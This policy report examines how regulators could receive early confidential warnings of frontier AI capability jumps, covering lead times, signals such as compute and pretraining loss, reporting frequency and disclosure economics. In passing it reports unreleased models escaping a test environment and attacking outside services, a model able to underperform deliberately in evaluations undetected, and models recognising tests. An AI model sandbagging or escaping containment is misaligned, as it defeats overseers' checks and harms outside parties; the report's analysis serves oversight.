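# How regulators can get early private signals about jumps in frontier AI capability

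## What AI companies know before governments do

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. It has a new model for weeks or months before its customers can use it, and in that time its staff know things about the state of the technology that governments do not. Some of this knowledge is important to governments because the newest models can find and exploit flaws in well-defended computer systems. In this report, a channel is a regular arrangement for getting such private information to a regulator. Bank supervisors and drug regulators have run channels for decades. Channels for AI are new and, at the federal level in the United States, largely voluntary.

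American government laboratories led the development of nuclear technology, and a defence research agency paid for the early internet, so officials had their own experts to consult. Private companies built AI, however, as Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) point out in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*. The United States houses about three quarters of the world's AI computing power, and the private sector owns almost 94 percent of that. The same few firms also have much of the expertise needed to judge the risks.

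### One model from training to release

GPT-6 Astra is a convenient model to follow because OpenAI wrote about it both before and at its release in September 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. These stages overlap, since safety tests, staff use and the training of later versions happen at the same time.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest training run to that date, using more than 100,000 processors at a site in Texas, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). During a run, the developer can save and test snapshots of the unfinished model, so it has a rough idea of how capable the finished model will be before training ends. An outsider can learn that the data centre exists, and perhaps how big it is, but not what the run has produced.

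On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Under the company's safety rules, a model has critical capabilities if it can, largely on its own, find previously unknown security holes and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of hardened systems. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Before such a disclosure, a model is an undisclosed model, one known and available only inside the company that trained it. Astra stopped being one no later than 7 August, though customers still could not use it.

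Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, before or without release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, Astra had to pass alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend) before staff could use it. Staff use was restricted at first, then widened as Astra was used as a coding agent, with monitors that could page a human to stop the work. At this stage a company learns how the model behaves on real tasks, and OpenAI based its monitoring of outside customers on what it had learned from its own staff's use. The public read about this on release day. Since November 2026, under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four non-governmental research organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, have evaluated the company's models and safeguards on site.

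Meanwhile, testing confirmed the suspicion from early August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark in which models build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it also tested the model on 20 more recent flaws in V8, which runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did well on those too, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led sessions, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that the model met the critical threshold.

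Two days later, on 3 September, a limited set of organisations got access. Paying users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days". A small group of testers got the strongest cyber functions first.

Lead time runs from when a regulator learns of a capability to when it is released or spreads outside the company. For Astra it was at least 27 days, counting from the August announcement to the first limited release. The definition includes spread because capabilities can reach the outside world without a release. In July 2026, as the think tank IFP recounts, unreleased OpenAI models (not Astra) broke out of an internal test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. Theft of an unreleased model would also spread its capabilities outside the company.

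AI companies sometimes build and use models they don't plan to release. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had a "Model 2", stronger than its best released model, Mythos 5, and that staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. The company had no plans to release it and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Regulators will miss such models if companies report to them only when planning a launch. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* calls this a loophole in current US policy and cites the extreme case of Safe Superintelligence, a developer that has never released a model and whose work the government cannot see at all.

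### How large the gap is

The same institute puts the capabilities of undisclosed models about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. It attributes this gap to the weeks engineers need to make a model refuse harmful requests, build the infrastructure that makes it cheap enough to run, and improve it on the tasks customers care about. The institute also cites OpenAI's o3, which the company announced in December 2024 and released four months later. This example shows how long a finished model can take to become a product. But the public knew of o3 during those four months, so the delay is little evidence of how long OpenAI had kept the model secret before December.

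A newer estimate comes from Anthropic's figures for Model 2, and it depends heavily on the measure used. On the company's version of a general capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Model 2 stood 1.5 points above Mythos 5. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August disclosures, equates that to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well the model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the lead, because the company had no reason to improve the general skills of a model meant for internal work. That seems plausible, and it means that a single figure in months can hide a large lead in the ability a government most wants to know about.

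By November 2026 the reported gap was larger. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain in internal tests. The sources are anonymous, many are worried employees, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But the claim has some support beyond their accounts, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis. Mills also reports a debate over whether to keep future frontier models internal.

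The gap between internal and external deployments may grow. Companies now often give a new model to selected partners before releasing it to the public, which the America First Policy Institute thinks is probably widening the gap. If AI speeds up AI research, the same eight-week delay will also contain more progress. However, competition for customers encourages companies to release models sooner, because they earn nothing from a product they withhold.

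Governments need warning of capability jumps, not of every new model. A capability jump is a gain in what models can do that is clearly larger or earlier than the prior trend implied. The standard example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026, for which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. Model 2, by the company's account, was not a jump of that size. The definition depends on the prior trend, which people draw differently. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper line. The independent research group Epoch AI, however, saw no recent speedup in its own measurements as of August 2026. Two honest observers could therefore disagree about whether there was a jump to report.

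### What early notice is good for, and who would get it

The clearest use is in repairing software. A model that can find unknown flaws can find them for defenders first, provided defenders get the time, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* speaks of a "defender's window" before such abilities become widely available. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an idea of its length. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards, trailed closed models in cyber capability by six to seven months as of October 2026. (On general capability the lag has averaged only four months since January, by Epoch AI's index.)

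A government that waits for the launch probably loses more than it seems, even though the 27 days of notice on Astra are short compared with half a year. Criminals and foreign intelligence services may get round the safeguards on a released model long before an open equivalent exists, and a government has no time to prepare if a model is stolen. Repair is also slow, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, an open model, could turn Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

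Other defences take longer than a patch. IFP worries that in fields such as biology, countermeasures to a new capability might not be ready in time, and Egan and colleagues argue more generally against waiting for a threat to appear when the remedy takes time to develop. They also argue that because AI moves faster than the policy cycle, early regulation tends to rest on projections, and that officials who can see what models actually do are better placed to write narrow rules. Without that information, officials may write rules that cover only older models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two named Anthropic models; according to reports that the America First Policy Institute cites, a successor finished training late that month and faced no such limit.

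Several American bodies could receive a warning. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure defend their networks, and the Treasury looks after the financial system. Egan and colleagues propose making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks. IFP proposes giving it at least $84 million a year and letting it advise senior officials directly. The America First Policy Institute wants companies to report to the NSA and the Treasury as well, because it argues that these offices can harden systems and weigh the consequences for national security. In Britain the natural recipient is the AI Security Institute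 (UK AISI), which also tests frontier models, and in the European Union it is the Commission's AI Office. Few of these bodies are regulators in the strict sense, but this report uses the word for all of them.

### The channels and the two tests

Some of the most instructive channels are outside AI. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, asks business contacts around the country about business conditions and publishes a summary, the Beige Book, eight times a year. Bank examiners supervise large banks continuously and read their internal papers, and the law keeps these exchanges confidential. Before companies apply for approval of a product, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) meets with them to discuss what evidence it will want.

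CAISI and UK AISI test some AI models before release, and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary US scheme for early government access. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring large developers to report certain risks or incidents. Employees can also tell a government what their employer has not disclosed, though few will unless the law protects them from retaliation.

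Two tests apply to every one of these. Does the warning come early enough to act on? And is it true and complete?

How much notice is enough depends on the action. Twenty-seven days may be enough to patch some important software, but not to write a regulation. If the company never releases a model, there is no launch date to count from, so the relevant period is how long the company has been using the model before the government hears of it.

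A company's report can be incomplete or wrong even when the company isn't lying. The company can leave something out or report it late. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July. A company can also warn of a jump that did not happen, or be wrong about its own model. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test. More seriously, it found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

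The two tests are also in tension, as Astra's dates show. The August notice was early but said only that OpenAI could not rule out a critical capability. A government that waited for the firm finding on 1 September would have had two days before the first outside organisations got the model.

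## Choosing which signs to ask for and how often

OpenAI's August notice on Astra came early because the company gave it before it was sure. A government that wants even earlier notice has to ask about signs that appear before a model is finished, and these are less reliable predictors of what the model will be able to do.

IFP, the Institute for Progress, proposes five categories of information for companies to share:

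- measures of general AI capability and of what drives it
- measures of the skills that AI research needs, such as coding and choosing experiments
- each company's own use of AI in its research
- its safety practices and incidents
- the documents that set out how its models should behave

IFP wants companies to publish most of this voluntarily but accepts that some should go only to the government. It wrote the list to track the automation of AI research, and the last two categories are of little help in telling whether a capability jump has happened. Five narrower signs are more useful for early warning. They appear in roughly the order below, with some overlap.

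### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to make a model. No other sign comes earlier, because the company has to reserve the processors and so knows the planned figure before the run starts. Compute is also a single number, which makes it attractive to lawmakers. California's law on frontier developers, for instance, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

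But compute measures what goes into a model, and developers get more out of each operation every year. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in December that the company had used under 10^26 operations each to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and a trigger at 10^26 would have missed them. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the models' compute were typically too high, so a government could not have relied on outsiders to identify which models exceeded the threshold.

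A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public data and published designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about one forty-fourth of the compute needed in 2019 for the same result. Their largest runs were ten million times smaller than a run of 10^26 operations, so the figures may not hold at the frontier. A government could keep lowering its threshold to match, but it would then hear from more and more companies that had nothing new to report.

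An unusually large training run is still a reason to look closer. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. When the evaluation group METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it projected capabilities six months ahead and said that an especially large increase in compute or an algorithmic breakthrough could break the trend. Compute reports would reveal the increase in compute but not the breakthrough, so they are better for deciding which companies must report than for recognising a jump.

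### Pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens in the sample, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Engineers can follow loss during the run, before the model has learned to act as an assistant or an agent, and Kaplan says loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

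In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's loss record and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

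The cause is less clear. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so the gains from two years of ordinary research arrived at once. If so, the steep line may not last. This matters a great deal for a forecast but less for a warning, because a gain far above the prior trend is a capability jump whatever caused it, provided that lower loss did make the models more capable.

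That proviso is the main weakness of the measure. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Models improved enormously in those years, mostly through later stages of training. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. A regulator watching only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

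The opposite error is also possible. In 2026, loss broke its trend but two broader capability indices did not. To explain this gap, METR researchers hypothesized in early December that models may differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

A regulator also can't rank companies by loss, because, as Mowshowitz notes, scores depend on how a company splits text into tokens and on the data it uses. It is more practical to ask each company for its own record of loss on a fixed sample and watch for changes in slope. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Reporting them confidentially would prevent most of that disclosure to competitors, and the reports could include unreleased models.

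### Tests on unfinished models

Developers can also test the snapshots they save during a training run. Unlike loss, these tests measure skills directly, but they usually understate what the finished model will do, because it may still undergo reinforcement learning and users will attach tools to it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models in a minimal set-up with models of the same generation in the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and break a task into steps). In late 2024, the best scaffold raised average success on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, by almost 40 percent over the minimal set-up.

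A high score on a snapshot is therefore worth reporting at once, but a low score is only weak reassurance. Low scores may become even less reassuring, because a model that recognises a test can behave differently in it. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit and colleagues found that recent models can increasingly tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the environment looks fake.

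Testing also takes time. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that one of its evaluations should in theory take about a day to run, but in practice takes at least one to two weeks because runs fail and staff must check whether the model cheated. A government would soon fall behind if it insisted on fully evaluating every snapshot itself, so for this sign it would depend largely on the company's results.

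### The share of research done by AI

If AI does more of a company's research, the next models may arrive sooner. The share of research done by AI is therefore a sign of future jumps, sometimes before anyone has started training those models. IFP suggests asking how often people review AI's work and how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by humans.

Different measures of how much AI speeds up AI development give very different results. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, in another of METR's notes, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies individual researchers are more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff informally put their speedup at about 12 times. Yet on the company's internal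 capability index, progress from October 2025 to October 2026 was only about twice as fast as in the year before.

Cotra explains how the last two figures could both be right. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and working faster doesn't give them more of it. If time and computing power count equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the researchers' speed, so they must work four times as fast to make discoveries twice as fast. Progress also comes from companies training on more computing power. To double overall progress through research alone, discoveries would have to come two to three times as fast, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find. A regulator who heard "12 times" without this reasoning would badly overestimate the jump to expect.

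No outsider has examined the question more closely than METR, which had deep access to Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers. A confidential channel could carry the evidence to regulators, but it might not settle the matter, since METR says that much of what was redacted had several plausible readings. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a true speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR guesses perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration is due to AI.

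### Results on finished undisclosed models

Test results on a finished model are the best evidence of what it can do, and they come last. METR's time horizon is a common way to express them. METR first measures or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then has the model attempt all the tasks. It assumes that the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. The number β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This is a measure of difficulty, and it does not mean that the model worked unaided for that long.

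The time horizon estimated for a single model is quite uncertain. In an analysis for METR (2026), Alexander Barry found that the margin of error is often a factor of two in both directions. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7. The trend in horizons is more robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but one systematic error could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. The greater uncertainty in individual horizons is a problem for regulators because a jump usually shows up first in a single model.

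The newest models are also the hardest to measure. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A regulator should therefore ask for results by type of task, and for the difference between the undisclosed model's results and those of the company's best public model on the same tests.

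### Judging a jump against a trend

To call a result a jump, someone has to choose a measure, draw a trend line through earlier models' scores, extend it to the new model's release date and see how far above the line the model scores. On Epoch AI's capability index, for example, the best score rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, a little over one point a month. At that rate, a model released six months later should score about 165, and one that scored 170 would be between four and five months ahead of the trend.

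The margin of error on a score is usually two or three points either way, equivalent to two or three months of progress, so a smaller jump could be noise.

The best-known disagreement is over Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That same month Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, told a congressional subcommittee that recent models were on trend. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) recounts that researchers predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a version of SWE-bench would reach 87 percent in early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 percent at the start of 2026,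 and Mythos scored 93. He also argues that AI systems had been finding unknown flaws in real software since 2024.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Meserole's evidence is about software engineering and finding flaws, while the jump that Epoch AI saw was in exploiting them. His benchmark result also looks different when Mythos is compared with rival models instead of the forecast. Mythos scored six points above the forecast, but it failed on 7 percent of the problems, while its rivals had failed on about 20 percent. The Forum's members have an interest in their products seeming predictable, but Meserole still favours early warning. He says officials knew too little about the trend and wants stronger channels for informing them.

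The regulator also has to choose whose trend the line follows. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic had a similar speedup only in late 2025. A model that is a jump by Anthropic's record could therefore partly reflect Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. For a government worried about new dangers, the frontier as a whole is the better baseline, because a capability that another company already has is not new to the world. The company's own trend is more useful for guessing what it will do next. Either way, the regulator should choose the measure and the line before the results come in, because otherwise the company can pick the ones that make its model look ordinary.

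### How old the news is

A good sign is of little use if the report arrives late. Suppose a company reports every 90 days and takes the full 30 days allowed after each period to file. On average, an event is 45 days old when the period ends and 75 days old when the report arrives. An event on the first day of the period is 120 days old by the time the report arrives.

Capability grows in the meantime. IFP cites a doubling time of roughly seven months, or 213 days, for the length of software tasks that models can complete. That length grows by a factor of 2^(d/213) in d days, so it increases by 28 percent in 75 days and 48 percent in 120. *METR Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of about three and a half months for more recent models. The table shows growth at both rates, first for the average age and then for the greatest age.

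| Reporting period and time to file | Average age | Greatest age | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 30 to file | 75 days | 120 days | 28% / 48% | 63% / 118% |
| 30 days, 30 to file | 45 days | 60 days | 16% / 22% | 34% / 48% |
| 30 days, 7 to file | 22 days | 37 days | 7% / 13% | 15% / 27% |

At the faster rate, capability more than doubles before a government receives the oldest news in a quarterly report. Monthly reports with 30 days to file would leave the government as far behind, at worst, as quarterly reports did at the slower rate. Cutting the filing time to a week helps almost as much as moving from quarterly to monthly reports, and probably burdens the company less.

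The percentages refer to the length of tasks, which is not quite the same as difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The table also assumes steady growth. In a jump, capability grows faster than the trend, so the government would be further behind than these figures suggest.

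The right frequency therefore depends on the sign. According to gw, outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs last three to four months. Monthly loss figures would give a regulator several readings during such a run, while quarterly figures might give only one. Plans for compute change more slowly, so a quarterly report is probably enough if it covers runs that have not yet started. If finished models are about two months ahead of the public frontier, as the America First Policy Institute estimates, news of them that is 75 days old will typically arrive after the launch. Even monthly reports, with an average delay of 45 days, would leave only about two weeks. A company should have to notify the regulator within days when a snapshot or finished model crosses an agreed test score. Setting that score lower would give earlier warning but cause more false alarms.

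## Why firms tell regulators the truth, and when they do not

A rule that companies must notify a regulator when a model crosses an agreed score works only if they report the score honestly. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied situations in which one side knows something, the other must act on it, and the two don't want quite the same action. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this theory into models where the informed side can say anything and nobody can check, and models where it can keep quiet but cannot lie. Economists who work on law enforcement have separately studied when people will report themselves.

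### Statements nobody can check

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot check, such as an executive telling an official by phone that the next model is only a modest step forward. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that cheap talk can still convey information, but the speaker in effect reveals only which of a few ranges the truth lies in. The listener can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

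Suppose a model's capability is a number between 0 and 1, and the regulator at first thinks every value equally likely. The regulator wants to act on the true value, but the company wants it to act as if the value were 0.1 lower, because a lighter response costs the company less. If the regulator believed exact figures, a company at 0.8 would report 0.7. If the regulator corrected for this by adding 0.1 to every report, the company would report 0.6, and so on until the figures were useless.

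A cruder question does better. Let the regulator ask only whether capability is above or below 0.5. If it believes the answers, its best estimate is 0.25 after "below" and 0.75 after "above". A company at 0.55 would like the regulator to think 0.45, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so it answers "below". So does every company up to 0.6. Once the regulator allows for that, its two estimates rise to 0.3 and 0.8, and then companies up to 0.65 answer "below". The line keeps moving up by smaller and smaller steps and settles at 0.7. The estimates are now 0.35 and 0.85, and a company at exactly 0.7 wants the regulator to think 0.6, which is halfway between them. No company gains by giving the wrong answer. In symbols, the cut-off c solves

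c − 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

which gives c = 0.7.

The regulator can't get a finer answer than this. In this version of the model, each range must be shorter than the one below it by four times the gap between what the two sides want (lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Dean, 2017). Here the gap is 0.1, so each range must be shorter by 0.4. Ranges of 0.7 and 0.3 fit, but a third would need a negative length. With a gap of 0.05, the regulator could distinguish three ranges, with cut-offs at about 0.53 and 0.87. With a gap of 0.25 or more, it would learn nothing.

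Even one honest answer about whether a model is past 0.7 cuts the regulator's root-mean-square error from 0.29 to 0.18. But the regulator can't choose the threshold about which the firm will answer honestly. If the danger starts at 0.5, it can't learn whether a model has reached that point just by asking.

An admission that hurts the company is also more precise than a reassurance, because "above" narrows the value to between 0.7 and 1, while "below" covers everything from 0 to 0.7. OpenAI's notice that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra was such an admission, at least to the extent that OpenAI expected the notice to hurt it.

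The theorem still holds, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and repaired errors in part of the proof. It applies only loosely to regulators because the model describes a single encounter, whereas a developer deals with the same officials repeatedly and may want to keep their trust. However, the theory does not guarantee that talk will be informative. Dean notes that there is always another stable outcome, in which the speaker's statements are unrelated to what it knows and the listener ignores them.

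### Evidence the regulator can check

Verifiable disclosure is information the receiver can check, so a company can withhold it but not falsify it. Test logs and direct access to a model come close to this. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained why companies that try to show the good results and hide the rest should fail.

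Grossman imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may leave the label blank but may not lie on it. A buyer who sees a blank label reasons that the box can't hold three apples, because the seller would have written "at least three" and charged more. The same goes for any other number above zero, so a blank label means an empty box. By the same logic, "at least six" means exactly six, and the seller can do no better than write the true number. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but not misreport it. The buyer presumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything.

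For a company that wants to seem less capable, the unfavourable news is a high score. Suppose a test of dangerous skills is scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the regulator assumes that a silent company has an average score of 50. Every company below 50 will then show its result. The silent ones now average 75, so the regulator raises its assumption, and companies between 50 and 75 come forward as well. The average among those still silent rises to 87.5, and the process continues until only a company with the top score has no reason to disclose. The regulator therefore learns every company's score without a law that requires disclosure.

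In practice this inference often fails, most easily because the regulator doesn't know whether there is anything to disclose. Milgrom admits that the result depends on the buyer being able to verify a claim like "I have reported everything I know." A government that has never heard of an undisclosed model can't infer anything from a company's silence about it. Even if the government knows about the model, the company may not have run the test, and so may have no result to disclose.

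In the invented example, suppose there is an even chance that a company has no score to show. The regulator can no longer assume the worst of a silent company, and its best estimate of that company's score settles at about 59. Companies that scored above 59 then keep quiet, and the regulator cannot tell them apart from companies that never ran the test. If the chance of having no score is only one in ten, the estimate settles at about 76, and fewer companies can hide their scores. A regulator therefore gains a good deal from a list of which models exist and which tests the company has run on them, even before it sees any results.

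A firm's claims can also be hard to check. Grossman's theory covers claims that an outsider can check for free, such as the number of oranges in a box. It doesn't cover a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and a firm's claim of "not a significant advance" is closer to that. A test score seems easier to check, but less so if a model can deliberately underperform without detection, as OpenAI found Astra could when pushed.

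Grossman suggests that sellers can offer a warranty when nobody can verify quality at the time of sale. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, which anyone can observe. A regulator could apply a similar idea to a developer's confidential estimate of a new model's capability. It would compare the estimate with the model's performance after release, and the developer would face an agreed consequence if the model turned out far stronger than estimated. This wouldn't help with a model that the developer never releases.

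Officials also have limited time. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has many facts but the buyer can take in only a few, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. That is another reason for a regulator to choose the benchmarks itself.

Finally, people may be less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a disclosure game. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and on average they accurately predicted how receivers would react. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. AI regulators get little feedback, because frontier releases are infrequent and regulators may never learn about models kept inside a company. They also can't always act on suspicion, because an agency that restricts a company usually has to give reasons and evidence.

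### Penalties for hiding

If silence isn't damning in itself, the law can make it costly. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analysed people who have done something harmful and must decide whether to confess. Someone who confesses pays a certain sanction, r. Someone who stays quiet faces an inspection with probability p and, if caught, a larger sanction, s. People confess if

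r ≤ p × s

The authority should therefore set the sanction for confessing no higher than the expected sanction for hiding. At that level people commit the harmful act just as often as before, but the authority saves the money it would have spent investigating those who confess. It must still inspect people who report nothing, even if everyone guilty is confessing, because the threat of inspection makes the guilty confess.

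Training a powerful model is not an offence, so a developer that reports one has no sanction to pay. Reporting can still be expensive, and it also has benefits. Adapted to this case, the condition is that a company reports if

B + p × F > C

where B is the benefit of reporting, p the chance that the regulator discovers the concealment, F the fine, and C the cost of reporting.

In this example, a company expects that reporting a jump will delay a launch and cost it $400 million. If it hides the jump, it runs a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine, so the expected fine is $100,000. These figures are invented, though fines in some current state laws are roughly $1 million. The company does better to hide the jump unless it expects almost $400 million of benefit from reporting. Certain detection would hardly change this, since the fine would still be only $1 million.

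The table shows how large the fine would have to be to deter hiding if reporting brought the company no benefit. In the last two rows, the company expects only a one-in-ten chance that a report will cause a delay.

| Expected cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 10% | $4 billion |
| $400 million | 80% | $500 million |
| $40 million | 10% | $400 million |
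| $40 million | 80% | $50 million |

A regulator that checks more often and responds to most reports without delaying anything can use a fine one-eightieth as large. This is probably easier than persuading a legislature to approve a $4 billion penalty.

The chance of discovery also depends on what the company hides. Anyone can see what a model does once it is on sale, but proving that the company knew months earlier is much harder unless the regulator can read internal test records or talk to employees. If a company can be fined billions for failing to report a jump but nothing for a false alarm, it will protect itself by reporting every model as a possible jump, and the regulator will have to find the real ones itself.

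### What companies gain

Fines are a small part of the calculation, so B and C matter more. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, gives a good idea of what a developer hopes to get from working with a government. It is a lobbying document, so it is better evidence of the terms OpenAI would accept than of its private motives.

OpenAI wants predictability above all. It proposes a single federal framework that would replace state laws on the same risks. Companies would have to let CAISI test their most capable models before release, but if CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the company could release the model without penalty. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. In effect, OpenAI offers the government more information in return for limits on what the government can do with it. These limits lower C, and a company is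 more likely to report if it knows the worst that could happen as a result.

The government also has resources companies can't get elsewhere. OpenAI mentions classified intelligence, expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear defence, and secure computing facilities. A developer may need a tester with a security clearance to find out whether its model would help someone build a weapon. The government is also a large customer. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that haven't been through a recognised safety evaluation, which would make testing a condition of selling to them.

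Early contact gives a company some influence over the rules. Its input can help officials who don't know where to set a threshold, but they should notice what it leaves out. OpenAI's blueprint would require companies to report serious incidents involving "deployed" models. If that means models released to customers, the requirement would not cover the July 2026 breakout of OpenAI's unreleased models. However, the blueprint also proposes periodic checks by outside assessors on highly capable models in internal use.

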